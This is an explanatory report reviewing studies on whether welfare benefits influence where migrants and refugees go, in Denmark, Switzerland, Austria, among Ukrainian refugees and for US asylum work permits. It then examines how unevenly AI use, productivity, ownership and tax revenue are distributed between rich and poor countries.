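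Start Aid mainly offers evidence on whether benefits redirect migrants from one country to another. The Danish registers cannot show whether a person who did not come to Denmark went to Sweden or stayed at home, but Agersnap and colleagues thought it implausible that Danish benefits would decide whether someone left Afghanistan. Adema's method makes a similar assumption by treating the total number of emigrants as given. The evidence on returns is thin. Departures were 27 percent higher than expected after the second cut, but their elasticity over all three periods was −0.24, with a standard error of 0.17.

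Agersnap and colleagues warned that governments might compete to cut benefits unless they coordinated, because the people Denmark deters become another country's responsibility. Adema, whose estimates are lower, concludes that cuts do little to reduce migration but cause the harm to refugees and their children that other research has found.

Nine in ten newly arrived refugees had no job after a year, so of the groups in this research, they are the closest to people in an economy where many live on transfers. Their response is a better guide to such an economy than that of migrants who expect to live on wages. But Start Aid only cut Danish benefits from well above the Nordic level to roughly that level, and most of the people it affected were choosing between Denmark and another rich country. A basic income paid from AI wealth could open a far larger gap with poor countries, where people would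 be choosing between migrating and staying at home.

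## What other studies find about benefits, jobs and where migrants go

People who avoided Denmark after 2002 may have been reacting to its stricter asylum law as much as to its lower benefits. Studies of moves within one country largely avoid this problem, because the same asylum law and border rules apply throughout the country. Benefits vary from place to place within both Switzerland and Austria, and researchers have used official records in each to see whether immigrants move to where benefits are higher. They found that immigrants in Switzerland hardly did, while many refugees in Austria did.

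### Moves between Swiss municipalities

Switzerland has no federal law on social assistance, the benefit of last resort for people without enough to live on. Cantons and municipalities pay for it from their own taxes (Borrelli and Kurt, *Welfare dependency of foreign nationals during the pandemic*, 2021), and benefit rates vary widely. Distances are short and there are few barriers to moving, so welfare migration is likely to show up here if it exists. Ferwerda, Marbach and Hangartner, in *Do Immigrants Move to Welfare?*, used the records of everyone who received social assistance between 2005 and 2015. These records show both where immigrants moved and whether they claimed benefits there, while most earlier researchers knew only where they had moved.

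The main figures come from Immigration Policy Lab's *Do welfare benefits determine where immigrants move?*, a summary by the research group behind the study:

| | Swiss citizens | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who move and claim in a new municipality, per year | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Average change in monthly benefits after a move | +CHF 15 | +CHF 22 |
| Extra recipients per year if a municipality of 10,000 people raises benefits by CHF 100 a month | 1.2 | None |

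A recipient who moved from a municipality at the 20th percentile of benefit levels to one at the 80th would have gained CHF 142 a month, about $153. Immigrants who moved gained an average of CHF 22 a month, or 15 percent of that amount. This is a demanding benchmark, since people who already lived in generous municipalities could not have gained as much. But the average gain is also close to what we would expect if movers had ignored benefits, because they would then have been roughly as likely to lose money as to gain it.

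Places with generous benefits may also attract immigrants for other reasons. To account for this, Ferwerda and colleagues used the introduction of standard benefit guidelines published by the Swiss Conference for Social Assistance (SKOS in German). During the study period, some municipalities came under the guidelines through cantonal rules, and some dropped them. The researchers compared immigrants' chances of moving to or from these places with those of similar immigrants in comparable places that had not adopted the guidelines. They again found little sign that immigrants moved to get higher benefits. Immigrants on benefits who did move tended to choose larger municipalities, cheaper housing and places where more people from their own background lived.

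Contrary to Borjas's theory, a rise in Swiss benefits attracted a few citizens and no immigrants. One possible reason is that claiming is riskier for a foreigner. A 2019 reform tied the renewal of residence permits and naturalisation to independence from social assistance, according to *Eroding Social Citizenship?* by Hümbelin, Strazzeri and colleagues. The reform came after the data of Ferwerda and colleagues end, but it tightened an existing link between welfare and migration policy. Some foreigners with only temporary admission also receive less than the guideline rate, by as much as 40 percent according to the Swiss Refugee Council's *Social welfare* (2025).

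The study can show whether benefits affect where people move within Switzerland, but not whether they attract people from abroad, because its records begin only once a person is living there and claiming benefits. In the United States, the same research group followed 208,060 immigrants between 2000 and 2016, while states were extending health coverage to more children and pregnant women. It got a similar result, finding that immigrants did not move to the states that offered more.

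### Refugees' first free move in Austria

The Austrian government assigns asylum seekers to the country's nine states by a quota based on population. Asylum seekers have no say in where they are sent and usually lose their basic support if they leave their assigned state. Once the government approves their claim, they may live anywhere in Austria. *The Impact of Welfare Benefits on the Location Choice of Refugees* (Dellinger and Huber, 2021) examines where they choose to live after approval.

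Austria grants asylum to people who meet the terms of the Geneva Convention on refugees, and subsidiary protection to people who do not meet them but whose lives would be in danger at home. In 2016 a single person with asylum and no job could claim €838 a month in any state. Styria, Burgenland and Salzburg denied this benefit to people with subsidiary protection, who received €320 to €365 a month if they lived outside a refugee camp. They could more than double their income by moving to a state that paid them the full benefit, such as Vienna.

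Dellinger and Huber had records for 32,433 refugees who gained protection between 2012 and 2017, nearly half of them Syrians. Of those assigned to states other than Vienna, 44 percent had moved to another state within five months, and 88 percent of the movers went to Vienna. A big city has jobs and compatriots as well as benefits, so the move to Vienna alone proves little. The useful comparison is between the two groups of refugees, who had the same reasons to like Vienna but did not always have the same benefits. These are the shares who left each state:

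| State | Benefits for subsidiary protection | Left: subsidiary protection | Left: asylum | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salzburg | Lower | 45.8% | 34.3% | +11.5 |
| Styria | Lower | 52.0% | 52.3% | −0.3 |
| Burgenland | Lower | 78.7% | 77.0% | +1.7 |
| Carinthia | Same | 46.7% | 60.5% | −13.8 |
| Tyrol | Same | 9.1% | 16.7% | −7.6 |
| Vorarlberg | Same | 8.0% | 12.8% | −4.8 |

Where benefits were the same, people with subsidiary protection were less likely to leave than people with asylum, probably because they could stay in state housing while people with asylum had to move out within four months. Where their benefits were lower, this difference disappeared or reversed. On a simple average, their departure rate was 8.7 points lower than that of people with asylum in the three states with equal benefits and 4.3 points higher in the three where their benefits were lower,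 which suggests that lower benefits raised departures by 13 points. Dellinger and Huber's main estimate, which adjusts for age, sex, nationality, timing and the length of the asylum procedure, is 10.8 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The estimate rises to 15 points if Carinthia is the only comparison state. Tyrol and Vorarlberg may be poor comparisons because they offered unusually good help with housing.

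The effect is large in percentage points but small relative to the increase in income. Dellinger and Huber calculate that full benefits would have cut departures by about 18 percent while raising incomes by up to 162 percent, an elasticity of −0.11. For someone in a camp, whose income includes free housing, they estimate an elasticity of −0.27.

Some states also changed their benefits during the period, which allows a second test. In April 2016 Lower Austria stopped paying the full benefit to people with subsidiary protection, and Dellinger and Huber estimate that this raised departures by about 15 percentage points. In January 2017 the state cut the benefit to €572.50 a month for people who had spent less than five of the previous six years in Austria, which mainly affected those with asylum. The share of them leaving rose from 40 percent in the third quarter of 2016 to 57 percent in the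 first quarter of 2017, while it continued to fall in the comparison states. Burgenland made almost the same cut, of about a third, in April 2017, but there the share leaving fell from over 75 percent to roughly 40 percent. Dellinger and Huber suspect that landlords who had been housing asylum seekers for the state began renting cheaply to refugees with asylum. If so, the supply of housing had more effect than the benefit cut.

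Dellinger and Huber's sample may exaggerate the main effect. To focus on people likely to depend on benefits, they included only refugees who registered with the public employment service at least once after gaining protection. Registration is a condition of claiming the full benefit. People with subsidiary protection who stayed in Styria could not claim it, so they had less reason to register than those who moved to Vienna. If many of those who stayed never registered, the data would overstate the share who left, though some would have registered anyway to find work.

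In *Opportunities or Benefits*, Gallegos Torres, Steinmayr and Wett (2026) compared refugees in Austria who gained protection when benefits were higher or lower, and in districts and months when employers had more or less trouble filling jobs. More generous benefits slightly reduced refugees' employment, while greater hiring difficulties raised it. Both effects lasted about two and a half years, but the effects on where refugees lived within Austria lasted longer. Neither benefits nor the job market affected the chance that a refugee would leave the country.

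That last result does not show that benefits fail to keep people from leaving, because hardly any refugees in Austria can leave. They do not have the EU citizen's right to take a job in another member state, and Dellinger and Huber describe moves abroad as exceedingly rare. A change in benefits can therefore have little effect on departures.

### Why the two countries may differ

The Austrian benefit gap was much larger than the Swiss one. Even the Swiss benchmark of CHF 142 a month comes to about CHF 1,700 a year, while a single refugee with subsidiary protection in Salzburg or Styria could gain about €5,700 to €6,200 a year by moving. Because moving has a fixed cost, the Austrian gap could be large enough to make moving worthwhile for many people for whom the Swiss gap would be too small.

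Moving was probably also easier in Austria than in Switzerland. Refugees with asylum had to find a new home anyway, and most of those with subsidiary protection wanted to leave crowded and often remote camps. Borjas made the same argument about immigrants arriving in the United States. The Swiss recipients already had homes, and many would have had children in school or relatives nearby. The Austrian sample was also made up of newly recognised refugees, few of whom could expect to find work soon, while the Swiss sample included immigrants of every kind who received social assistance.

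The Austrian case also differs from the Swiss one because Vienna offered full benefits, the country's largest job market and many compatriots, so a refugee gave up little by going there. A Swiss recipient looking for higher benefits might have had to accept more expensive housing or move away from friends. The two results are therefore compatible. With an elasticity as low as Austria's, benefit gaps as small as Switzerland's would lead few people to move.

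### Ukrainians and hypothetical countries

Asylum rules usually limit where refugees arriving in Europe can settle. Ukrainians who fled the Russian invasion of 2022 are an exception, because the EU lets them choose the member state in which they apply for temporary protection. Joop Adema, who reanalysed the Danish cuts, ran an experiment with this group together with three colleagues. *What drives refugees' location choices?* (Adema, Chargaziia and colleagues, 2023) set out the design in advance, and the results appeared in *PNAS* in 2025.

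The method is a forced-choice conjoint experiment. Each person sees two imaginary countries side by side and has to pick one. The countries differ in several features, and a computer sets each feature at random. Countries with high wages are therefore no more likely than others to have generous benefits or a familiar language, as they might be in reality, and the researchers can separate the effect of each. There were eight features:

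- average take-home pay, from about €400 to €2,500 a month
- benefits for someone out of work, from nothing to 30 percent of the average wage
- child benefit, from nothing to 10 percent of the average wage per child
- the cost of a one-bedroom flat
- whether it is easy to find a job that matches one's qualifications
- whether one has friends or family there
- whether one knows the language
- whether the country is within 500 kilometres of Ukraine

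Researchers asked 3,348 Ukrainian refugees to imagine that they had to leave the country they were living in, then showed them three pairs of possible destination countries to choose between. A rise of one standard deviation in wages made people 16.4 percentage points more likely to choose a country, according to the abstract on the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments. A rise of one standard deviation in social assistance added 4.5 points. The standard deviation measures how much wages or benefits vary across European destinations, weighted by population (Adema, 2025). Being able to find a suitable job easily added 15 points, according to ifo Institute's *Job opportunities are more important to refugees from Ukraine than social benefits*, and mattered more than having friends or family in the country or knowing its language. Wages and jobs were also decisive for refugees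 who were out of work.

Panu Poutvaara, one of the researchers, says that wage differences play an almost four times greater role than differences in social benefits. This describes Europe as it is, where wages vary a great deal, and doesn't mean that a euro of wages matters four times as much as a euro of benefits. The ifo Institute reports that €500 more in average wages added 9 points, or 1.8 points per €100. Social assistance would have the same effect per euro if one standard deviation of it were €250 a month. The actual figure may not be far from that, since the 2023 plan lists benefits for unemployed Ukrainians of zero in Poland, about €200 in the Czech Republic and €502 in Germany. This rough calculation assumes that each extra euro counts equally, but it suggests that wages matter more partly because they differ more between countries. AI wealth could make transfers differ just as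 much.

Choosing an imaginary country has no real consequences, and people may give the answer they think respectable. The researchers tried to limit this by varying many features at once, which makes it less obvious what any one answer reveals. They also found that people who in the experiment cared most about jobs or language were more likely to have settled in countries where they had those advantages. This is some evidence that the answers reflect real preferences, though people may also come to value what they already have.

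The experiment offered no option to stay at home, and everyone surveyed had already left Ukraine, so it can detect only what influences people's choice between destinations. In the plan, Adema and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ferwerda and Gest with ordinary residents of five countries in the Middle East and North Africa, most of whom presumably had not migrated. Access to welfare, democracy and job opportunities were the three strongest influences on their choice of destination, ahead of the share of people from the same ethnic background and the distance from home. People who have yet to leave may therefore give benefits more weight than the Ukrainian results suggest.

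An earlier, less controlled survey pointed the other way from the Ukrainian experiment in *PNAS*. *High self-selection of Ukrainian refugees into Europe* covers 472 refugees in Kraków and 1,094 in Vienna in the spring of 2022. Those in Vienna were more willing to stay, and the researchers suggested that public support and living conditions were decisive, rather than the presence of other Ukrainians. But Vienna also has higher wages than Kraków, and the refugees who travelled that far were better educated and more often had a job before the war. The experiment is better evidence on the effect of benefits because it varies them separately from everything else.

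### Work permits and US asylum applications

If jobs attract refugees more than benefits do, the right to work might attract them more than any payment. The US Department of Homeland Security made this argument in February 2026, when it proposed to restrict work permits for asylum seekers. Clemens, Nice and Rigol (2026) examined the evidence behind it in *Economic and Magnet Effects of Work Authorization for Asylum Seekers*.

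The department's main precedent was a reform that took effect in January 1995. Before it, asylum seekers could get a work permit soon after applying. Since then they have had to wait 180 days. Applications to the immigration service fell by nearly 80 percent between 1995 and 1999. Clemens and colleagues point out that a 1996 law moved many cases from the immigration service to the immigration courts, where people apply for asylum as a defence against deportation. Total applications across both routes fell much less, and almost all of that fall was among Salvadorans and Guatemalans. Many Salvadorans had rushed to apply before a legal deadline in January 1996, and Guatemala's civil war ended that December. Applications from other nationalities rose for two years after the reform. When Mexicans are also excluded, the remaining applications followed much the same path as applications in Europe,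 which had made no such change. By 2024 court applications had reached 959,000 a year, over 13 times their 1999 level, with the same waiting period in force.

The department also noted that 89 percent of the applicants it turned down or referred to the courts in 2024 had already received a work permit, which might suggest they had applied in order to get one. Clemens and colleagues attribute the figure to delays. The average court case decided between 2020 and 2024 took 2.3 years, and 78 percent took longer than 180 days. With waits that long, most applicants receive a permit before their decision, whatever their reason for applying.

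Their third test concerns the surge in applications after 2021, which came mainly from a few nationalities. Applications from Venezuelans rose from about 4,400 a year to 86,400, and Cuban applications surged after Nicaragua dropped its visa requirement for Cubans in November 2021, which opened a land route to the US border. The same permit rules apply to every nationality, so if permits had caused the surge, applications should have risen broadly, and most among people with weak claims. But the growth in a nationality's applications had almost no correlation (−0.10) with how often its earlier applicants had won asylum.

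These tests make it unlikely that permits triggered the surge, but they are weaker evidence on whether permits matter at all. A rule that stays the same cannot explain a sudden change, but it may still influence where people go once a crisis makes them leave. Venezuelans also applied in large numbers in other countries of the Americas, which shows that many were leaving anyway, but not why some preferred the United States. Of the three tests, only the 1995 reform involved a real change in policy, and it delayed permits by months without abolishing them.

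European research on work rights points the same way. *The Determinants of Refugees' Destinations* (Di Iasio and Wahba, 2023) found that existing communities of migrants and earlier asylum applicants were the strongest attraction for first-time asylum applicants choosing among EU countries between 2008 and 2020, and that bans on work deterred few of them. *Why do asylum seekers come to the UK?* (Cuibus, 2026), a review for the Migration Observatory at Oxford, suggests why a ban might matter so little even to people who want to work. They may not know the rules, expect to work illegally, or care more about their prospects after a decision than about the months before it. The Ukrainian experiment concerned those longer-term prospects, so its finding on jobs does not conflict with the results on work bans.

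Cuibus finds the strongest evidence for two influences other than benefits: the chance of winning asylum and the right to bring in family members afterwards. The evidence on benefits is mixed, and almost all of it concerns people who already have refugee status. He finds no evidence on whether support during the application affects where people apply.

### Access to benefits and the amount spent

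A country may spend heavily on benefits and still keep newcomers from claiming them. In *The implications of welfare generosity and welfare access for migration strategies*, Guzi and Mýtna Kureková (2025) studied legal migration from 186 countries to 19 rich countries between 1990 and 2020, measuring access to benefits separately from spending. They measured access with an index by the political scientist Edward Koning, which scores how closely immigrants' legal rights match those of natives in seven areas, including pensions, health care, housing and social assistance. The average score rose from 57 to 68 over the period, while average social spending rose from 19.5 to 24.4 percent of GDP.

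Their model has this form:

arrivals per 100,000 people in the origin country = a × access + s × spending + other influences + a constant for each pair of countries + a constant for each year

The other influences include incomes, unemployment, entry rules and the number of migrants already in the destination, all measured the year before. Because each pair of countries has its own constant, the estimates show whether migration between two countries rose after the destination opened its benefits to migrants or spent more on them.

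A rise of 10 points in access was associated with 5.6 more arrivals a year per 100,000 people in the country of origin. Total spending had no clear effect, but more spending on health and old age was associated with fewer arrivals, and more spending on the remaining programmes, mainly disability, family and unemployment benefits, with more. Guzi and Mýtna Kureková suggest that ageing populations may explain the result for health and old age, since they strain public finances and lead to higher taxes, which may deter migrants. They also cite a 2020 study by De Jong and colleagues of movement among 25 European countries, which found that family benefits attracted young adults with children and that spending on old age attracted people near or past retirement. Higher unemployment benefits did not attract any particular group and were associated with fewer arrivals.

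The estimate for access is suspiciously large. The average flow was 14 migrants per 100,000 people, so a 10-point increase, only about 16 percent of a typical score, goes with a 40 percent rise in migration (5.6 more migrants per 100,000). That implies an elasticity of around 2.5, compared with the 0.3 that Kahanec and Guzi found for access to social assistance. Some of the difference may come from the growth of the European Union. The data include migration within it, and citizens of new member states gained the right to work in other countries at about the same time as access to benefits there. The model controls for changes in entry rules, but only through an index that counts reforms and weights them from 1 to 4 by importance.

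The results for Africa fit this explanation. Africans had no comparable right to enter, and access had no significant effect on their migration. Total spending did have a significant effect, and an extra 1 percent of GDP was associated with 0.65 more arrivals per 100,000 people. The researchers also offer other reasons, including that many Africans come as refugees or to join their families and that news of changes in benefit rules may not reach them.

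Guzi and Mýtna Kureková also studied departures from the 15 destinations that record them. Better access to benefits did not make migrants less likely to leave, except among African women. More spending on health, family and unemployment benefits went with more departures, including to Africa, while more spending on pensions went with fewer departures overall. The researchers conclude that generous benefits make migrants more mobile rather than keeping them in place. That is possible, but destinations record departures less reliably than arrivals, and benefits may have risen in years when people were leaving for other reasons.

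### How the evidence compares

| Study | Setting | Effect tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferwerda and colleagues | Recipients of social assistance in Switzerland, 2005–2015 | Moves between municipalities | CHF 100 a month more attracts 1.2 extra citizens a year per 10,000 residents and no extra immigrants |
| Dellinger and Huber | Newly recognised refugees in Austria, 2012–2017 | First move between states | Much lower benefits raise departures by about 11 points |
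| Gallegos Torres and colleagues | Refugees in Austria | Later moves and emigration | Lasting effect on moves within Austria, none on leaving it |
| Adema and colleagues | 3,348 Ukrainian refugees in Europe | Stated choice between imaginary countries | One standard deviation more in wages adds 16.4 points, in social assistance 4.5 |
| Clemens and colleagues | US asylum applications since the 1990s | Whether work permits attract applicants | No relationship found |
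| Di Iasio and Wahba | Asylum applicants in the EU, 2008–2020 | Choice of EU country | Existing communities matter most, work bans little |
| Guzi and Mýtna Kureková | 19 rich countries, 1990–2020 | Legal arrivals and departures | More arrivals with better access, no clear effect of total spending; access has little effect on departures |

Jobs, wages and existing communities generally influence migrants more than benefits do. Benefits matter most when migrants expect to live on them, the difference in benefits between places is large, and moving is easy. The Austrian refugees met all three conditions, and asylum seekers in Denmark also appear to have responded more than other migrants. Most of the studies cover people who had already left home, so they are better evidence on whether benefits affect where migrants go than on whether benefits increase the total number of migrants.

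None of the researchers observed a country where transfers are comparable to wages. The largest benefit gap they measured directly, the Austrian one, was about €500 a month for a single person. Even in the hypothetical countries in the Ukrainian experiment, benefits for an unemployed adult never exceeded 30 percent of the average wage.

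## How unevenly AI wealth is spread between countries

A country can pay its residents transfers comparable to wages out of AI wealth only if that wealth reaches its government. Talk of an "AI divide" often runs together four separate gaps between countries:

| Gap | What differs between countries | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Use | How many people and firms use AI, and how much | Productivity |
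| Productivity | How much more people produce with AI | Wages |
| Ownership | Who owns the AI firms, chips and data centres | Income from profits |
| Tax revenue | How much AI income the government can tax | Benefits |

In the formula for expected income abroad, productivity affects the wage w, while tax revenue limits the benefit b and any basic income. AI can therefore make a country where most people live on wages richer even if foreigners own all of the AI, but a country where many people live on transfers also needs a tax base to fund them.

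### Use

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) measures AI use as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. In the second quarter of 2026 the world figure was 18.8 percent, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Microsoft's latest results. Together with Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), it gives these figures for richer and poorer countries, which Microsoft calls the Global North and South:

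| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft says the divide is widening, which is true in percentage points. The ratio between the two groups has hardly changed, because their user numbers are growing at similar rates.

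The countries that use AI most are not the ones that build it. More than 70 percent of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates, 64 percent in Singapore and nearly half in Ireland, France and Norway. The United States ranks 21st, at 33 percent.

Counting users gives equal weight to someone who tried a chatbot once and someone who works with one all day. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude in August 2025. They divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with 2 percent of the people and 4 percent of the use scores 2. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The average working-age person in Singapore therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as the average working-age Nigerian. Claude is only one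 product and is unusually popular with programmers, but ChatGPT use is also uneven, with less than 1 percent coming from low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026).

Among businesses, the gap between India and the United States is smaller. According to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (2026), about 23 percent of formal firms in India report using some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, though the difference is larger for advanced applications.

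Poor infrastructure explains much of the lag. Nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, and AI use drops sharply where GDP per person is below $20,000. Language matters too. In Malawi and Laos, whose languages provide little text for training AI models, fewer people use AI than income and internet access would predict.

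### Productivity

Nobody has measured how much AI has raised output in each country. Researchers instead look at how much of a country's work AI could speed up and how much time AI users seem to save.

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, estimated the first for 141 countries. They took scores from the International Labour Organization for how far current AI could take over or speed up the tasks in each occupation, and averaged them according to how many people do each job:

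national exposure = sum of (workers in each occupation × exposure of that occupation) ÷ all workers

Suppose office jobs score 0.5 for AI exposure and manual jobs score 0.1. A country with 60 percent of its workers in offices then has an exposure of 0.34, and one with 10 percent has 0.14. Actual exposure ranges from 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has a large financial sector, to 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm. Office and knowledge work makes up 61 percent of employment in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique. The share of white-collar workers alone accounts for 91 percent of the variation in exposure between countries.

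Luxembourg's exposure to AI is 2.6 times Burundi's, a much smaller gap than that between Singapore's and Nigeria's use of Claude. This suggests that poor countries use AI even less than their mix of jobs would allow. But nearly 70 percent of Burundi's score comes from subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers, each of whom counts as slightly exposed. If chatbots are no use to them, the true gap in exposure is larger.

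Countries whose exposure is 0.10 higher tend to have about 20 more AI users per 100 working-age people in Microsoft's data. But once Murugan and colleagues accounted for income and the share of white-collar workers, exposure added almost nothing to the prediction of AI use. They also had to assume that a given job involves the same tasks everywhere, and they had no suitable employment data for China, Canada or Saudi Arabia. Exposure doesn't predict wages or jobs either, because using AI to speed up a task may make a worker more valuable or unnecessary.

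Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimated the time that AI already saves. They used records of about a million Claude conversations at a time, each matched to a work task, and scaled them up to the whole market:

value of time saved = conversations × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage

Using Claude saves an estimated 3.2 hours when changing a piece of software and 0.3 hours when answering a customer's question. Across 86 countries, the estimated savings total $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of their combined GDP. Other assumptions about Claude's market share give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion, and the hours are a model's estimates rather than measurements of real work.

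The formula uses local wages, so an hour saved in a poor country is worth less. The average white-collar wage is $7,778 a month in the United States and $1,740 in India after adjusting for local prices, which makes the same saving worth about four and a half times as much to an American firm. Poor countries also have fewer workers in the jobs where people use AI. Fan and Nguyen measured this with an index that is zero when AI use is spread evenly over well-paid and badly paid jobs and close to 1 when nearly all of it is in well-paid jobs. The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Fewer than 5 percent of Tanzanian workers are professionals, so most of the workforce has barely benefited. The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, which may mean that people in more occupations are using AI, or only that Claude's customers have become more varied.

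Time saved raises pay only if workers keep some of the gain. Fan and Nguyen leave open how workers and employers split it. They also cite a 2026 survey in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which most firms reported no measurable effect on productivity or employment so far.

### Ownership

The United States is far ahead in computing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, puts 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but 0.6 percent of its data-centre capacity, and only 5 percent of those data centres are ready for AI, according to the World Bank.

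A company in one country may own a data centre in another. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre gains construction work, some permanent jobs and perhaps property tax, but the profits go to the owner. UNDP warns that countries with fragile, fossil-fuelled grids could end up hosting energy-hungry "data farms" that bring them pollution and little income.

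AI sales are also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Taiwan has a large stake through TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). AI talent is concentrated too. A Carnegie Endowment study of over 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, found that three-quarters worked for employers in the United States or China, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026).

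These figures show where companies are based, but their shareholders may live anywhere. Norway has none of the five big owners of computing power, but its state oil fund holds shares in most large American technology companies, and the fund's returns help pay for public services. Most poor countries have no such fund.

### Tax revenue

Tax statistics do not list AI profits separately, because companies such as Google and Microsoft earn them alongside income from advertising and ordinary software. Researchers therefore have to infer the size of the tax gap from who owns AI and how governments tax companies.

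Under the usual rules, a government can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a branch or some other fixed presence in the country. Selling subscriptions over the internet often does not create such a presence. The right to tax then goes to the country where the company is based, or to one where it records its profits. Ireland collects a great deal of tax from American technology firms this way, so the tax revenue does not always go to the country where a company's owners are.

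Governments can still tax sales of AI to their own residents, but the residents pay most of that tax through higher prices. Suppose people in one country spend $1 billion a year on subscriptions from an American company. A 15 percent sales tax would raise $150 million, mostly from the country's own residents. If the company makes a profit of 30 percent and the United States taxes it at 21 percent, the American government gets $63 million. This is a smaller sum, but it is new money for the United States because it comes from income earned abroad.

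Poorer countries could lose more through wages. If an American AI service replaces a call centre in Manila, the Philippine government loses the workers' income tax and social contributions, and the sales tax on what they bought. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* warns that a fall in labour's share of income would hurt government revenue unless countries find new ways to tax capital. That is hard for a country whose residents own little of that capital. If AI instead makes Philippine accountants more productive and better paid, the government collects more tax without owning any AI.

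### Why the gaps may widen

In *The Next Great Divergence*, UNDP compares AI with the steam engine. Incomes barely differed between the world's regions in 1800, but by 1900 the industrial powers were far ahead. UNDP expects a similar gap if AI spreads first to countries with the electricity, internet access and skills to use it. In Asia and the Pacific, about a quarter of the population is offline, and only about one in four city residents and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet. A fixed broadband connection costs 31 percent of average monthly income in low-income countries, compared with 1 percent in rich countries, according to the Center for Global Development.

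Weak infrastructure may only delay a poor country's gains from AI, but capital leaving the country could make it poorer. In 2020 Cristian Alonso and colleagues at the IMF modelled this in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, treating AI as capital that can do the work of people. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 a year and replaces one worker. A firm that pays its workers $40,000 a year saves $30,000 by buying it, while a firm that pays $5,000 has no reason to buy it. Because wages are higher in rich countries, firms there install more machines and gain more each time the machines improve. The higher returns also draw investment out of the poor country, whose output falls for a time. In a version of the model where machines replace only unskilled workers, the goods a poor country exports can lose value permanently.

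The United States received $67.2 billion in private AI investment in 2023, 8.7 times as much as China, the next highest. This fits the model, though it does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to poor countries. A later IMF model, *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), combined countries' exposure to AI with their readiness for it and their access to data and chips. In its estimates, AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones.

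The Center for Global Development is most concerned that cheap labour could lose its advantage. Countries such as Bangladesh have grown by making clothes for less than rich countries can, and India and the Philippines by answering phones and writing software for less. If machines make labour a small part of the cost, low wages matter less and buyers can move production closer to home. The Center repeats an estimate that Bangladesh could lose up to 60 percent of its garment jobs to automation by 2030. This upper limit covers robots and sewing machines as well as AI.

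Evidence from South Asia so far points the other way. The World Bank reports that the industries there most exposed to AI are attracting more international partnerships and becoming more integrated into global supply chains. AI may be making their workers more useful to foreign customers, at least while companies still need people for part of the job. This evidence does not rule out later losses if AI becomes able to do the whole job.

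### Why they may narrow

Poor countries can benefit from AI without building it. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that they do not need very expensive all-purpose models, but must adapt AI to local languages, data and institutions. The Bank favours "small AI", meaning cheap tools for specific tasks that run on ordinary phones and work with a poor connection. Farmers, teachers and health workers already use some of them. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) puts the possible gain at a century's progress in a decade, provided that governments quickly improve power supplies, connectivity, skills and institutions. These conditions are demanding, because poor countries have struggled with all four for decades.

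Good models are also getting smaller. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B is an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run without paying its developer. According to Stanford HAI, it matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A smaller model needs less computing power, so a hospital or a local software firm could run one on its own machines.

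Lower prices help poor users most. Suppose two accountants each save ten hours a month with AI, one earning $3 an hour and the other $30. If the service costs $20 a month, the first gains $10 and the second $280. If the price falls to $2, the first gains $28, nearly three times as much as before, and the second $298. The richer accountant still gains far more in dollars, but at $20 many people on the lower wage would not have subscribed at all.

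AI can also help weaker workers catch up with stronger ones. In one large call centre, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average, and by more among inexperienced and less skilled staff. If the same happens between countries, AI could make workers in poor countries more competitive. At present, though, Fan and Nguyen's data show the opposite pattern within each country, where people in well-paid jobs use AI most.

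Rich countries may also face more of the disruption. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, and more than three times that share in rich countries. But the Center for Global Development argues that rich countries can retrain or support people who lose their jobs, while most workers in many poor countries have no formal contract or unemployment insurance.

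Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different gaps. The World Bank is optimistic about use and productivity, because a farmer or a clinic can gain from a tool that someone else owns. That gives little reason to expect ownership or tax revenue to spread. The United States could pay its residents a large basic income from AI profits even while wages in India were catching up with American ones.

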